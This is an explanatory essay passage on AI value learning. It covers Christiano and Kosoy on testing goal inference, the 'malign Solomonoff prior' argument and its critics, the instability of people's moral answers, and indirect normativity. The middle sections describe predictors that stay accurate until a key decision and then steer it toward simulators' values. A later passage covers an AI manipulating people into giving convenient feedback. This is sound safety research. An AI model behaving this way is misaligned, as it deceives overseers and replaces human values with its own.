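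Training an algorithm on artificial agents, as she suggested, would provide a test with known answers. Christiano replied that success with these agents would carry over to people only if the algorithm couldn't tell the two apart. An algorithm can detect that people solve sudoku puzzles even if it can't work out how to solve them as people do, so the artificial agents would have to solve them too. He expected that anyone able to build such agents would already have the powerful AI that the method was supposed to make safe.

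As a shortcut, Kosoy suggested having the simulated world generate a solution first, derive the puzzle from it and secretly give the agent the solution. Christiano doubted that this would work for every kind of problem, because puzzles made from a known solution can look different from those that arise naturally.

Kosoy also hoped to define manipulation formally, so that a machine could answer people's questions about the utility function without manipulating them. She had only rudimentary ideas about how to do this.

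### Programs that predict well until it matters

Tested predictions may also be less safe to rely on than they seem. Taylor worried that a system good at planning but mediocre at inferring people's goals might predict people correctly throughout training and then produce a plan for the wrong goal. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano described a stranger possibility that would affect even ideal Solomonoff induction. Mark Xu developed the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

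Xu first shows that the shortest program for a task may be roundabout. He invents a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to type one command that runs ordinary Python and write the rest in that. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them.

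Suppose someone uses Solomonoff induction to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from the beginning and picks out the keyboard. This second program may be shorter, because a universe can have simple laws and a simple initial state. A third simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings have evolved and run simulations of ours. Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise running time, so this program could have considerable weight. If the beings realised that someone was relying on their output, they could keep it accurate for years and then change it at an important decision to get a result they wanted.

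Xu estimates that a universe capable of producing such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to describe. A program that models our universe directly also has to specify where in it the data come from. Beings who simulate only important decision-makers have already narrowed this down, so the program containing them might be shorter.

The accurate and malign programs make the same predictions until the beings intervene, so no earlier test can separate them. In a later discussion with Kosoy, Christiano gave significant probability to malign programs outweighing accurate ones by a factor of 2^100 or more. At a factor of 2^100, the error bound would limit the method's total extra loss, compared with the accurate programs, to about 69. However, the beings would presumably concentrate the errors in the decisions they cared about most.

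One such decision would be choosing a utility function for a powerful machine. Xu discusses Christiano's idea that a desperate humanity might use Solomonoff induction to construct a utility function to control the entire future. The beings would have a strong reason to influence the result, which would then probably represent their values instead of ours.

### Replies to the argument

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns malign need not be longer than one that predicts well throughout. It doesn't need an instruction to switch, because the beings it simulates decide on the strategy themselves. The program that worries Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, includes the condition for its change of behaviour. In response to the objection that beings with different aims would cancel each other out, Xu suggests that one simple universe might have most of the influence over any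 given decision.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the difficulty that the beings would need to understand the universal prior well enough to control its predictions, while using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter replied that this would not be unusual, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

Cole Wyeth, previously sceptical of the argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction includes no assumption that it is running on a computer someone built, so it does not initially rule out data from inside a star or a dust cloud. A hypothesis about simulators who care about decision-makers explains why the data come from a decision-maker, which gives it an unjustified advantage.

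Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the other universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and would have to strongly want to influence worlds they could never visit. Their program would also lose weight as important moments passed without any intervention. Wyeth isn't sure that the question matters for AI safety, since any real machine could only approximate Solomonoff induction.

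In a comment on Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the problem is much more general and can arise for any powerful system that prefers simple explanations, describes the world in terms of its own observations, and can reason about what kinds of universe contain simulators. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also treats Solomonoff induction as inessential. Under Kosoy's proposal, an AI would describe the universe from a bird's-eye view rather than in terms of its own observations.

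She has also suggested changing the prior by adding a preference for computationally easy hypotheses. Xu thinks a speed prior might reduce the malign programs' weight, since the beings would need a very long time to evolve and then simulate other universes. Kosoy's version applies the preference only to the link between the universe and the AI's observations. It builds a hypothesis in steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior to represent the laws of physics. It will probably be short, but it may be slow.
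2. Draw a number, n, from a distribution with a high average.
3. Build a random machine with n internal states, which translates the program's output into observations. It runs quickly, but its description may be long.

Since every hypothesis gets a large allowance for this translation, the beings would no longer gain much by shortening it. Christiano wondered whether someone could exploit the allowance by simulating a giant universe that runs every possible computation, then using the translation step to select the one they wanted. Kosoy replied that selecting a program of k bits would require a particular machine with at least on the order of k states. The chance of drawing that machine at random is far below 2^(−k), so including the program directly would take fewer bits.

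Kosoy expected that she could turn this sketch into a theorem. Christiano remained uneasy because the universal prior probably has other flaws, and an attacker would need only one. Kosoy thought most such flaws would be harmless, since they would usually put the attackers at a disadvantage too.

### Asking people again

Ben can tell a machine that it has misunderstood him, a correction it can't get from a record of his shopping. Christiano doubted that a machine could learn more about his own preferences by observing him than by asking him questions. His answers would include many of his likes and dislikes, and many ways in which his preferences depend on facts he doesn't know, but he didn't think they would define a utility function.

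People's answers also change when they are asked again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people judged the same scenarios about patients in at least three sessions. Their answers were significantly less stable in the four scenarios with more trade-offs between the patients' features than in the two with fewer. Answers were also less stable when people found a scenario difficult, and modestly less stable when they took longer to answer. Asking again is therefore least reliable in hard cases, where a machine probably needs correction most.

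A changed answer may reflect a change of mind or only chance. Suppose someone has no settled view and favours the younger of two patients 70% of the time, at random. Over three sessions, this person has a 37% chance of giving the same answer every time and a 42% chance of changing answers exactly once, as someone would after a lasting change of mind. A machine that treated every change as moral progress would often be responding to chance, but one that averaged all the answers would be slow to detect real changes of mind.

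The instability of people's answers limits how well any model can predict new ones. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers to the General Social Survey within two weeks, so even a model that knew their first answers perfectly would have appeared to get about a fifth of the second set wrong. Predictions were much less accurate on the unfamiliar topics that Peng and colleagues tested.

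Tests that use averages can miss errors about individuals. In Steinhardt and Evans's election polling example, a candidate's support rises by 2% after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to the candidate, or 6% did and 4% switched away. A model could predict the total correctly but be wrong about who changed their mind.

Even a perfect score on new questions would show only that the model can predict people's judgements, including their mistakes. It also wouldn't rule out later failures in situations the test didn't include.

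### Predicting what people would conclude

Christiano's alternative is to predict where a person's own thinking would lead. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) makes precise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to specify a process for arriving at goals instead of the goals themselves. In Christiano's version, a simulated person would deliberate in a virtual environment for a very long time and then write down a utility function. The machine acts on its best estimate of what the person would write, without having to run the simulation.

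*Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the value of a world as how good the paper's author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano didn't think his formalisation was an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

This approach turns part of the question about values into a prediction of what people would conclude after thinking. Researchers could test the machine by asking many people to think about a problem for a week and comparing their conclusions with its predictions. They couldn't do this for a thousand years of deliberation, so they would have to hope that a machine that makes accurate predictions for a week of thought also does so for much longer periods.

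Kosoy doubted that a machine could reason usefully about a simulation that needed far too much computation to run. Christiano replied that people can pursue abstractly defined goals to the best of their ability, and that this seemed good enough. Kosoy also warned that if the machine learned its model of the person from observations, the designers would have to guard against malign simulations. Another participant in their discussions worried that the machine might influence the imagined person to write down an easy goal.

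Someone also has to decide which kinds of reflection count. *Legitimate Deliberation* points out that people don't always trust their own later opinions, for example because they may have forgotten relevant facts or be drunk or exhausted. An AI that accepted all future feedback as correct might manipulate people into giving convenient feedback, so it should accept only what people conclude by legitimate reasoning. The essay proposes that people and AI systems refine the idea of legitimacy together, in the hope that a roughly legitimate reasoner would keep improving. A commenter objected that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, and that slightly different starting points could lead to conclusions that each side would reject.

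### Looking inside the brain

Brain measurements could distinguish some explanations that fit the same behaviour. If Ben's brain showed the usual response to surprise when he opened the can at home, that would be evidence that he had expected tuna. But researchers can learn to recognise this response only by recording people they already know are surprised, either because the people say so or because the researchers arranged the surprise. A scan might reveal a mistake that Ben never mentions, but researchers could trust it only as far as they trusted the reports and experiments they had used to interpret it.

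In a discussion of Christiano's goal inference problem, one participant argued that two creatures could behave identically in every situation and still have different experiences, some of which might matter to their values. Brain data might reveal such a difference.
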